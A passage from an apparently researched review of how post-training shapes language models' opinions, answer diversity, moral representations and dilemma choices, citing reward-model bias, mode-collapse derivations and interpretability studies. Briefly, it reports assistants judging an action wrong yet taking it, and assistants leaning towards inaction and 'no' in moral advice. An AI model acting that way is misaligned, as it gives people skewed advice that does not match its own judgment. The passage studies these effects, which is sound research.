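Reward models also favour some opinions over others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. Because a reward model can score any answer, no refusals or unusable continuations get in the way. Elle converted the score r of each option c into an opinion distribution:

P(c) = exp r(c) / Σ exp r(c′)

The sum runs over all the options c′. The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. Rank correlations between pairs of reward models averaged 0.67 across all 60 groups and 0.91 across income groups. The best-matched groups included people from the American South, people with little formal education and people with incomes under $30,000. Telling the reward models which group to represent made almost no practical difference.

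These results are surprising if reward models are supposed to explain why assistants resemble well-off graduates. They look more like the base models' results and may have the same cause. Similar scores for all the options produce a nearly even distribution, which best matches groups whose members are evenly divided. Elle's ranking is therefore weak evidence about whose opinions reward models favour.

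Directly comparing opposing statements avoids this problem. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) gave open reward models pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, and all the models scored the left-leaning ones higher. The paper also trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements with explicitly political content removed. These models also scored the left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases.

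Part of a reward model's preferences comes from the base model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. A preference in a reward model may therefore come from pretraining, even though developers use the model to represent human raters.

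These findings don't conflict with preference optimization having little effect on opinions, because a reward model's preference need not reach the assistant. With β as the strength of the drift penalty, the ideal result of RLHF is:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

This multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. If the SFT model gives neutral answers 95% of the time and supportive ones 5%, and the reward model's preference triples the odds of a supportive answer, supportive answers rise to only about 14%. Bhatia and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.05 for PPO, at which a reward difference of only 0.055 would triple the odds if training reached the optimum. The penalty alone therefore probably doesn't explain why PPO changed their WildChat models so little. A low learning rate or a shortage of varied answers probably contributed.

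Ryan and colleagues found that Starling did not adopt its reward model's country preferences, so in this case the preferences did not transfer. Elle did not train any language models with the seven reward models, so it is unknown how many of their preferences would have transferred.

### From open recipes to commercial assistants

Most of the evidence that SFT matters more than preference optimization comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from a few public datasets. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers from OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023, whose disclaimers and agreeableness may be less common in newer SFT data. The people who wrote the PRISM questions were mostly fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and Europe.

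What counts as support is also unclear for some topics. On the topic "racism", DPO that preferred the opposing answers raised Llama 3 3B's measured support by 0.18 and its opposition by 0.15. Some of the answers counted as supportive may have argued that racism is a serious problem.

Commercial developers disclose little about their preference data. If a developer told raters to mark down one-sided political answers, for example, the preferred and rejected answers in each pair would differ widely in stance, and preference optimization could then move the model's opinions considerably.

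## Does post-training narrow the range of answers a model gives?

Post-training can shift the average survey answer and make answers less varied, and a single score does not separate these changes. Suppose people's answers on a five-point scale split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%. An assistant that always gives the middle answer matches their average but has no spread. A second assistant, whose answers split 0, 10, 30, 30 and 30%, has almost as much spread as people do, but its average is 0.8 points higher. Both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.8 from the human answers and would score 0.80 on OpinionQA's scale. Unless researchers report the average and spread separately, a loss of spread can therefore look like a change of opinion. text-davinci-003 showed such a loss, usually putting nearly all its probability on one option.

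### Why preference optimization sharpens answers

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a single prompt, where r(y) is the reward for answer y, the quantity to maximize is:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model π from the reference model π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

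r(y) − β ( log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving this gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials and rescaling to sum to 1 gives the formula from the discussion of reward models above, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). The odds of one answer over another therefore change exponentially with the difference in their rewards.

Suppose the reference model supports a policy in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%, and the reward is 1 point higher for supporting answers. With β at 0.5, the odds of 1.5 to 1 grow by a factor of e², or 7.4, to about 11 to 1. With β at 0.1, they grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The table shows the share of supporting answers at the optimum.

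| β | Reward favours support by 1 | Equal rewards | Reward favours opposition by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 60% | 17% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 60% | under 0.1% |

When the reward favours the minority answer, the majority changes sides and, at low β, the spread almost disappears as well.

The example assumes that the reward consistently favours one stance, which can happen even when raters disagree. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the logistic function of the difference between two answers' scores matches the share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring answer. If 60% of raters prefer answers that support the policy, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model is evenly divided, the optimal model at a β of 1 would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split. At a β of 0.05, the value Bhatia and colleagues used for PPO, it would support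 the policy 99.97% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred those answers.

A model keeps giving varied answers if those answers earn nearly equal rewards. In the 60/40 example with β at 0.1, both stances keep at least a 10% share only if the reward for support is less than 0.18 higher than the reward for opposition, or less than 0.26 lower. The difference in reward between stances may often be that small, because Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a standard preference pair mostly take the same stance. Preference optimization could then make an assistant's style much more uniform while hardly changing how often it takes each stance.

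GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with common settings, even training that works perfectly produces a narrow set of answers. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally likely. When two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a good answer that was rare before training stays rare compared with an equally good common one.

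*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that collapse is avoided, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability at the optimum. But that probability can be too small to show up in an ordinary survey. In the example with β at 0.1 and a reward that favours support, an opposing answer would appear about once in 33,000 samples.

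### Measured losses of variety

The best-known experiment on this compares two stages of post-training and does not include a base model. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with RLHF, using PPO. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model. After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording, measured by distinct word sequences, and in meaning, measured by sentence embeddings.

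Their other measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. This measure is the closest to a split of opinion, since a model that sometimes supports a policy and sometimes opposes it contradicts itself. However, summaries of a single post are unlikely to contradict one another, so the result is only weak evidence that disagreement remains after RLHF.

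Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, variety across posts did not fall on the wording and meaning measures, so the reward model alone does not explain the loss. They found no clear difference between RLHF and SFT models trained to follow general instructions, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

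According to the derivation, a stronger KL penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model, but Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made summaries of the same post less varied. PPO may have stopped well short of the optimum the formula describes. If so, the formula is a poor guide to how much variety a particular model has lost.

Later work has mostly confirmed the loss. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the entropy of a model's responses fell continuously during RLHF. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF makes models worse at capturing the variety of concepts in people's responses. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems reduced variety even on problems the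 model had not solved. The paper attributes this to a carryover effect, in which answers become less varied on the problems the model solves and then on the others too. If the same happens with opinions, an assistant's political answers could narrow even when the preference data contain no politics.

The measured loss of variety may also depend on whether researchers read the probabilities of answer tokens or sample a set of answers. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token probabilities from variety in generated text, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

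### Predicting how a population splits

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* tested how well models predict the distribution of opinion within 22 American groups, such as Republicans or people with little schooling. The prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, and the researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. They then fine-tuned models on 3,229 Pew questions. The loss was the KL divergence of each group's answers from the model's, which is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people choose. It therefore discourages the model from concentrating probability on a few answers, as training with a reward can make it do.

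The table shows average Wasserstein distances (lower is better) on two sets of questions not used in the fine-tuning. The OpinionQA questions come from other Pew polls, and the General Social Survey (GSS) is run by a different organization.

| Source of the predictions | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Even split over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.308 | 0.383 |
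| Llama 2 7B, base, fine-tuned on surveys | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat, fine-tuned on surveys | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, base, fine-tuned on surveys | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Without fine-tuning on surveys, the chat version of Llama 2 7B did far worse than its base model, but the base model barely beat an even split. The chat model put high probability on a particular token, such as "A", so some of its error may come from a preference for a letter rather than from its opinions.

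Fine-tuning on survey data closed about half the gap between an even split and the resampled respondents for the 7B base model. The chat model, after the same fine-tuning, almost matched the base model on OpinionQA but not on the GSS. It could evidently still give spread-out answers despite its post-training.

The form of the training data mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the 7B base model only on each group's most common answer, its OpinionQA distance was 0.163, little better than with no fine-tuning. They also tested Modular Pluralism, an existing method in which models trained on different communities each write an opinion and another model chooses among them. It reduced errors in predicting the most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its estimates of how many people held each view were much worse than an even split, with a distance of 0.285.

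### Telling knowledge of disagreement from ignorance

The weak result for the 7B base model supports the objection that base models shouldn't be praised for the spread of their answers. As the OpinionQA example showed, an even split can score better than the majority answer without containing any information about what people think.

One way to test whether a model has learned where people disagree is to check whether the spread of its answers varies from question to question as people's does. Its answers should be nearly unanimous on whether parents should feed their children, and divided on gun control. The base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested failed a similar test on census questions, because their adjusted responses were spread almost evenly across the answer options on almost every question.

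In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Llama 2 7B learned something about how groups differ from fine-tuning on survey data, beyond a better average spread of answers. People with similar levels of education answer more alike than people with very different levels, so the model's prediction when the prompt names high-school graduates should fit people with some college better than it fits postgraduates. The base model's predictions did not show this pattern, but the fine-tuned model's did, even though the training data covered only two of the six education groups. Fine-tuning also improved predictions about as much for age groups, which were absent from the training data, as for the groups that were included.

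Newer base models do better, even without survey training. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested reproduced about 70% of the real differences between groups, which an uninformed model could not do. The objection is strong for small older base models and weaker for recent ones, although assistant-style text in the recent models' pretraining data may explain some of this ability.

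### Correlations between answers

A model can predict the right share for every answer and still combine the answers in ways that people do not. Williams and colleagues tested for this by having Phi-3 represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They used either persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a member of the group, or the Reddit adapters described earlier. For each group, they drew 500 answers to each World Values Survey question and averaged them. They then calculated the correlation between these averages across the ten groups for every pair of questions with ordered options. For example, the questions about religion and obedience have a positive correlation if groups that value religion highly also tend to value obedience highly.

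This gives one table of correlations for the survey respondents and one for each method. The researchers compared the tables using a second correlation, where 1 means the same pattern, and the root mean square error (RMSE), which also reflects how strong the correlations in the tables are. They shuffled the human averages between groups to get a score for no shared structure, and compared two random halves of the human respondents to get a ceiling.

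| Comparison with the human correlations | Questions: match | Questions: RMSE | Topics: match | Topics: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit adapters | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

The adapters and the persona prompts both recovered a little of how individual questions relate to one another. When the researchers grouped the questions into 12 topics, the adapters recovered none of how the topics relate, even though they matched answers to single questions better than the persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups. One explanation the researchers offer is that each group has a separately trained adapter, so the groups' answers can differ in unrelated ways, while the persona prompts all use the same model.

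Persona prompts made Phi-3's answers less varied than they were without a persona, and often reduced a group to one stereotyped answer. The adapters made the answers more varied, often more than people's answers, and so exaggerated the disagreement within groups. For liberals and conservatives, however, both methods gave less varied answers than people did.

Each correlation is based on the average answers of only ten overlapping groups. The correlations can show which groups differ on the same questions, but not whether a person who favours one policy tends to oppose another, because the model answered every question separately and simulated no individuals. Williams and colleagues suggest having the model complete whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with census forms, and their classifier could easily tell the completed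 forms from real ones.

### Restoring variety in assistants

Several methods change the reward so that the optimum itself is varied. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which leaves the reward alone for answers below a quality threshold. For an answer y above it, the new reward is:

r(z) + β ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

Here z is a good answer that the reference model gives often. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π₀(y), so every good answer has the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

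Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues instead train the model to drop incorrect answers while keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Suppose a reference model supports a policy in 42% of its answers, opposes it in 28% and is abusive in the other 30%. If only the abusive answers count as bad, MARA's target is an even split between support and opposition, while the target of Kruszewski and colleagues is 60/40. Keeping the reference model's proportions is useful only if they were already close to the population's.

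*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model to concentrate on one outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. If the reward for each stance were the share of people who hold it, this method could in principle reproduce the distribution of opinion among those people.

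A simpler approach is to reward variety during training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus for trying different tokens in the same context. The resulting models' answers varied more in wording and meaning than those of ordinary RLHF models, and were of comparable quality. According to the paper, reversing the direction of the KL penalty, an earlier remedy, had increased variety but lowered quality.

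However, more varied wording does not make an assistant's opinions more representative, and an even split between acceptable stances may be further from public opinion than a lopsided one. Of these methods, survey fine-tuning has the most direct evidence of bringing answers closer to a population's. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that assistants estimate opinion percentages better than they imitate respondents, so a researcher can also ask for the percentages and draw simulated answers from them, without retraining the model. This restores the spread of answers to each question, but drawing each answer independently removes any correlation between a simulated person's answers to different questions.

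## Do base models already represent moral distinctions?

Base models are poor at filling in questionnaires, so their scattered answers don't show that they lack moral knowledge. Researchers can also look for this knowledge by having a model classify short scenarios or by checking whether its internal activations separate right from wrong.

### Early evidence

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, the model reads a first-person account and predicts whether people would say the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. The researchers avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment and dropped examples on which their annotators disagreed.

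Most of the models tested on the ETHICS benchmark were first trained on it, so their scores combine pretraining with what they learned from the benchmark. The exception was GPT-3, a base model that saw only a few worked examples in its prompt. It got 73.3% of the ordinary commonsense examples right, compared with 50% for guessing, and 66.0% on a harder set filtered to reduce superficial cues. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained on the benchmark, scored 90.4% and 63.4%. Its large lead over GPT-3 disappeared on the harder set, so that lead may have come partly from superficial cues.

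Larger models and those pretrained on more text generally did better, so ethics benchmarks may mainly measure general capability, a concern *Safetywashing* (2024) also raises. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, and that researchers should say whose values they are testing. ETHICS tests the values of English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, although Indian annotators gave the same commonsense answers 93.9% of the time.

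In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for moral knowledge in the activations of BERT, an older model that learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They put good, neutral and bad verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?" and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's representations of these questions varied most. A phrase's position along this direction is its moral score. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4, so the score didn't depend on the verb alone.

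The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. They also picked out the better statement in 84% of 966 pairs from ETHICS, without training on the benchmark. But the method depended on the choice of verbs, since random sets gave a moderate correlation at best. The representations also came from SBERT, a version of BERT trained further to compare sentences, so pretraining alone may not explain the result. Still, assistant-style text in the pretraining data, a concern with recent base models, is an unlikely explanation because BERT learned mainly from books and Wikipedia.

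Both studies measure whether a model can predict human judgments, not whether it tends to act on them. A model needs the same knowledge to write a convincing villain as to write a hero. Schramowski and colleagues also used BERT's moral score to filter the output of GPT-2, a base model. In ten tries per opening, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71% of already toxic openings without the filter and 31% with it. The score affected what GPT-2 wrote only when a separate program applied it. Assistants can also judge an action wrong and still take it, as Reblitz-Richardson found with Meta's assistant.

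### Five moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, people's moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns, each linked to a different problem in human evolution. The usual five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care and fairness form a cluster centred on individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity form one that binds groups together. In the rival theory of dyadic morality, moral judgments largely reduce to perceived harm to another person. Studies of people often find several dimensions of moral judgment, but these are correlated.

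Yu and colleagues looked for the five foundations in seven matched pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They built a direction in the activations for each foundation, as described earlier, using about 200 scenarios. The contrasting scenarios included breaches of social convention, which are improper but not immoral.

They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation and that had not been used to compute the directions. They ran the posts through the models and calculated each post's position along each direction. If the care direction captures more than the wording of the original scenarios, posts labelled "care" should score higher on it than the social-norms baseline. They measured the separation as the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, divided by their standard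 deviation.

All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed a significant separation, from 0.16 to 0.71. Separation was usually strongest for authority and weakest for loyalty. Yu and colleagues conclude that a structure with several moral dimensions emerges from next-token prediction alone. But the separations are modest. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a labelled post would outscore a baseline item about 69% of the time at a separation of 0.71, and about 55% of the time at 0.16. These figures also come from whichever layer gave the largest separation, so a typical layer would show less.

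The effects of post-training differed between model families. The separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but it fell for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama 3.1 70B, no foundation changed by more than 0.14. The researchers measured these changes at the base model's best layer, so a fall could also mean that the separation had moved to another layer.

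Meta's post-training reduced the share of layers in which the direction was reversed, with the labelled posts scoring below the baseline. This share fell from 25% to 3% in the 70B model and from 33% to 4% in the 8B model. The directions therefore became more consistent across layers, even where the separation at the best layer hardly changed.

Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the activations while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire. The answers shifted as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The Qwen base models reacted about two to four times as strongly as their post-trained versions, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B reacted more strongly after post-training. The experiment shows that the directions can influence answers, but not how much the models rely on them when their activations are left unchanged.

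### Moral, grammatical and economic value

A direction that separates good deeds from bad ones might also separate other good things from bad ones. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, each written with four levels of grammatical error. In a second set of sentences, they kept the grammar correct and mentioned an irrelevant object, such as the watch on a nurse's wrist, at one of four prices. In the first set, people's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05.

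Several assistants confused morality with grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", a correct sentence, at −3.77. It gave 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water projects. Its ratings of economic value correlated more strongly with people's moral ratings of the actions (0.73) than with the objects' prices on a logarithmic scale (0.30). Its moral ratings, by contrast, hardly depended on grammar or price. Many larger assistants did not confuse morality with grammar.

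Base models used rating scales too poorly for this test, so Cho and colleagues compared activations in three matched pairs of base and post-trained models. They found a direction for each kind of value by contrasting good and bad examples, then calculated how strongly the sentences' positions along these directions correlated. Moral value was significantly correlated with both grammatical and economic value in the base models too, so the confusion between them doesn't require assistant training. The researchers suspect it comes from the many uses of words like "good" in pretraining text.

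The effect of post-training on the correlations depended on the model. The two versions of Qwen2.5 7B did not differ significantly. The correlations for grammar and economic value differed by 0.15 and 0.58 between the versions of Gemma 2 9B, and by 1.07 and 1.31 between those of Mistral Small 24B. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so a difference above 1 means they had opposite signs in Mistral's base and post-trained versions. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the entanglement as equal with and without post-training, which fits only the Qwen results.

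These differences come from measurements of single layers, and the sign of the correlation can vary between layers of the same model. In the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the correlation between moral and economic value was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. Mistral's post-training may therefore have moved a similar pattern to different layers.

### Moral content, any norm or the word "morally"

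In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) object to studies of this kind because a part of a model that affects moral answers could be responding to moral content, to the judgment of conduct by any norm, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of short phrases in which one is better than the other. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In a pair about prudence, someone inspects or forgets the tent before a camping trip. Others concern etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and some describe things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated the phrases without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

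They showed each phrase to seven matched pairs of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". A model's verdict is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones. They then examined the attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they ran the worse phrase with that head's output copied from the better phrase and recorded the change in the verdict, e. A head's share of the total effect on a pair is:

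share(h) = |e(h)| / Σ |e(h′)|

The sum runs over all the heads h′ in the model. Earlier tests had identified ten heads in each model that seemed to specialize in moral judgment. If so, they should carry a larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares, averaged over the models, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. With the word present, removing the ten heads' output weakened the verdicts by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other normative pairs. The heads therefore help to judge moral violations such as theft as well as other faults, such as a rude remark or a careless plan.

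The ten heads may not even be specific to norms. In prompts without "morally", they carried the same share for phrases such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair", which describe something good or bad happening to a person rather than anyone's conduct. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. A good score on ETHICS may therefore depend partly on a general ability to tell good from bad.

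Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as combinations of simpler features, gave another apparent sign of moral content, but the word "morally" explained much of it. The features that had seemed moral were almost as active for a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" as for a moral phrase, and they were nearly inactive when the word was absent. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions in a pair, so the models may contain moral features that this method missed.

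Instruction tuning changed how strongly the heads affected moral answers more than it changed each head's share of the total effect. The table shows how the total effect changed from each base model to its tuned version.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −48% | −13% | −33% | −46% | +13% | −14% | +20% |

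The heads' shares in each base model correlated with those in its tuned version at 0.87 to 0.97. The declines in the smaller models may come from the prompt format rather than from tuning weakening their moral judgment. The tuned models received plain text without their chat template, which may have lowered the probability they put on the 28 answer words, and the effects depend on that probability.

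### What remains specific to morality

The objection is strongest against BERT's moral direction, because Schramowski and colleagues contrasted good and bad verbs without comparing morality with other norms. Liga and colleagues built one direction from moral pairs and another from pairs about other norms, and found that the two pointed largely the same way. Adding the direction built from other norms shifted moral, normative and descriptive verdicts alike in all 14 models.

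It also complicates the interpretation of *Value Entanglement*. Cho and colleagues built their moral direction by contrasting heroic acts with horrifying ones, which also differ in how pleasant they are to read about. Their control ratings, such as the sizes of animals, had nothing to do with good and bad. The interference with judgments of grammar and price could therefore come from a general sense of good and bad rather than from morality in particular. The interference itself is well supported, because reversing the direction in the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B raised the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

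The finding of distinct moral foundations holds up better, because Yu and colleagues compared moral content with social conventions. Liga and colleagues consider it compatible with their own results, which show that both base and tuned models can identify which standard applies to a phrase. After five example sentences, the models completed a prompt made of the phrase followed by "is a matter of". They gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% by chance.

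This ability does not come only from recognizing typical moral topics. The researchers wrote new pairs that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on the models' activations for the main pairs identified the moral version in 90% of the new pairs.

However, this information seems to have little influence on the verdict. Liga and colleagues removed or altered the direction associated with moral words in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. This specifically weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair in seven of them, by 2 to 11%. Most of what produces the verdict apparently also produces other kinds of judgment.

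This also weakens the claim by Yu and colleagues that their results support moral foundations theory over the harm-based account. Separate directions show that a model distinguishes betrayal from cruelty as topics, which is compatible with the view that all moral judgments are based on harm. The two theories disagree about how people reach a verdict, and the models in the later study used largely the same attention heads to reach verdicts under every standard.

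Even these shared heads may not reliably influence what a model would choose. Liga and colleagues had the models choose between the two versions of each moral pair, labelled A and B. Removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models.

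## How do base models and assistants decide moral dilemmas?

A model can recognize that an action is wrong and still choose it, so researchers also test what models choose in moral decisions. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced MoralChoice, a survey of scenarios that each offer two actions, and gave it to 28 models. In the 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian can either slow down or accelerate and hit the person. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, both actions have a serious drawback, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), the scenarios come from ten rules of common morality, grouped under "Do not harm" and "Do not violate trust".

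The MoralChoice paper estimates how likely a model is to choose each action, how uncertain the choice is, and how consistent it is across wordings of the question. Two models can be equally likely to choose an action but differ in the other two measures. A model that helps the mother half the time may be evenly split under every wording, or it may always help under one wording and always refuse under another.

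Inconsistent answers are a serious problem for moral tests of language models. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing only the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments are unreliable.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

People tend to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from their own action, which is known as omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether language models share this bias. It compared a representative sample of 285 Americans with four assistants. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists them as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The study used thirteen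 dilemmas in which the better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, and nine collective action problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group.

In the moral dilemmas, the assistants favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a rule. In the collective action problems, they were more altruistic than people, but the same preference for inaction, called omission bias, may explain much of this. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The assistants also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

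A yes-or-no question can confuse a preference for inaction with a preference for the word "no". Suppose someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One version asks "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and the other asks "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A consistent respondent gives opposite answers. If p is the probability of "yes" to the question about leaving and q is the probability of "yes" to the question about staying, p and q should add up to 1. The bias towards "no" is then:

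1 − p − q

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, the respondent leaves 30% of the time under one wording and 50% under the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. The average is 40%, so this respondent also has a mild preference for staying.

Cheung and colleagues used reworded dilemmas of this kind with 474 new participants, and then everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" with another 491. The omission bias appeared again in both studies, and most of the assistants, unlike people, also leaned towards "no". GPT-4o was the exception, according to an earlier version of the abstract, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. On the Reddit dilemmas, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four assistants, according to 404 Media.

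The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models for chatbot use, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimization. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers, a common basis for alignment, are not enough to detect such biases. This is a plausible reason why preference optimization would fail to remove them, but it does not show that preference optimization creates them.

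The absence of bias in the pretrained version may only reflect scattered answers, like the base models' centrist scores on political tests. A model that answers "yes" half the time to every question has a p and q of 0.5, so it shows no bias towards "no" and no preference for inaction. Centaur shows that fine-tuning does not always produce the biases. But it learned from people's answers, and people have no comparable preference for "no", so its training could have removed a bias that was present after pretraining. Chatbot training may therefore have added the biases, or it may have made the model's answers decisive enough to reveal them.

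### What lies behind a "no"

The bias towards "no" is probably several effects that coincide in a yes-or-no question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them tested at several reasoning settings. He asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, and listed either "yes" or "no" first.

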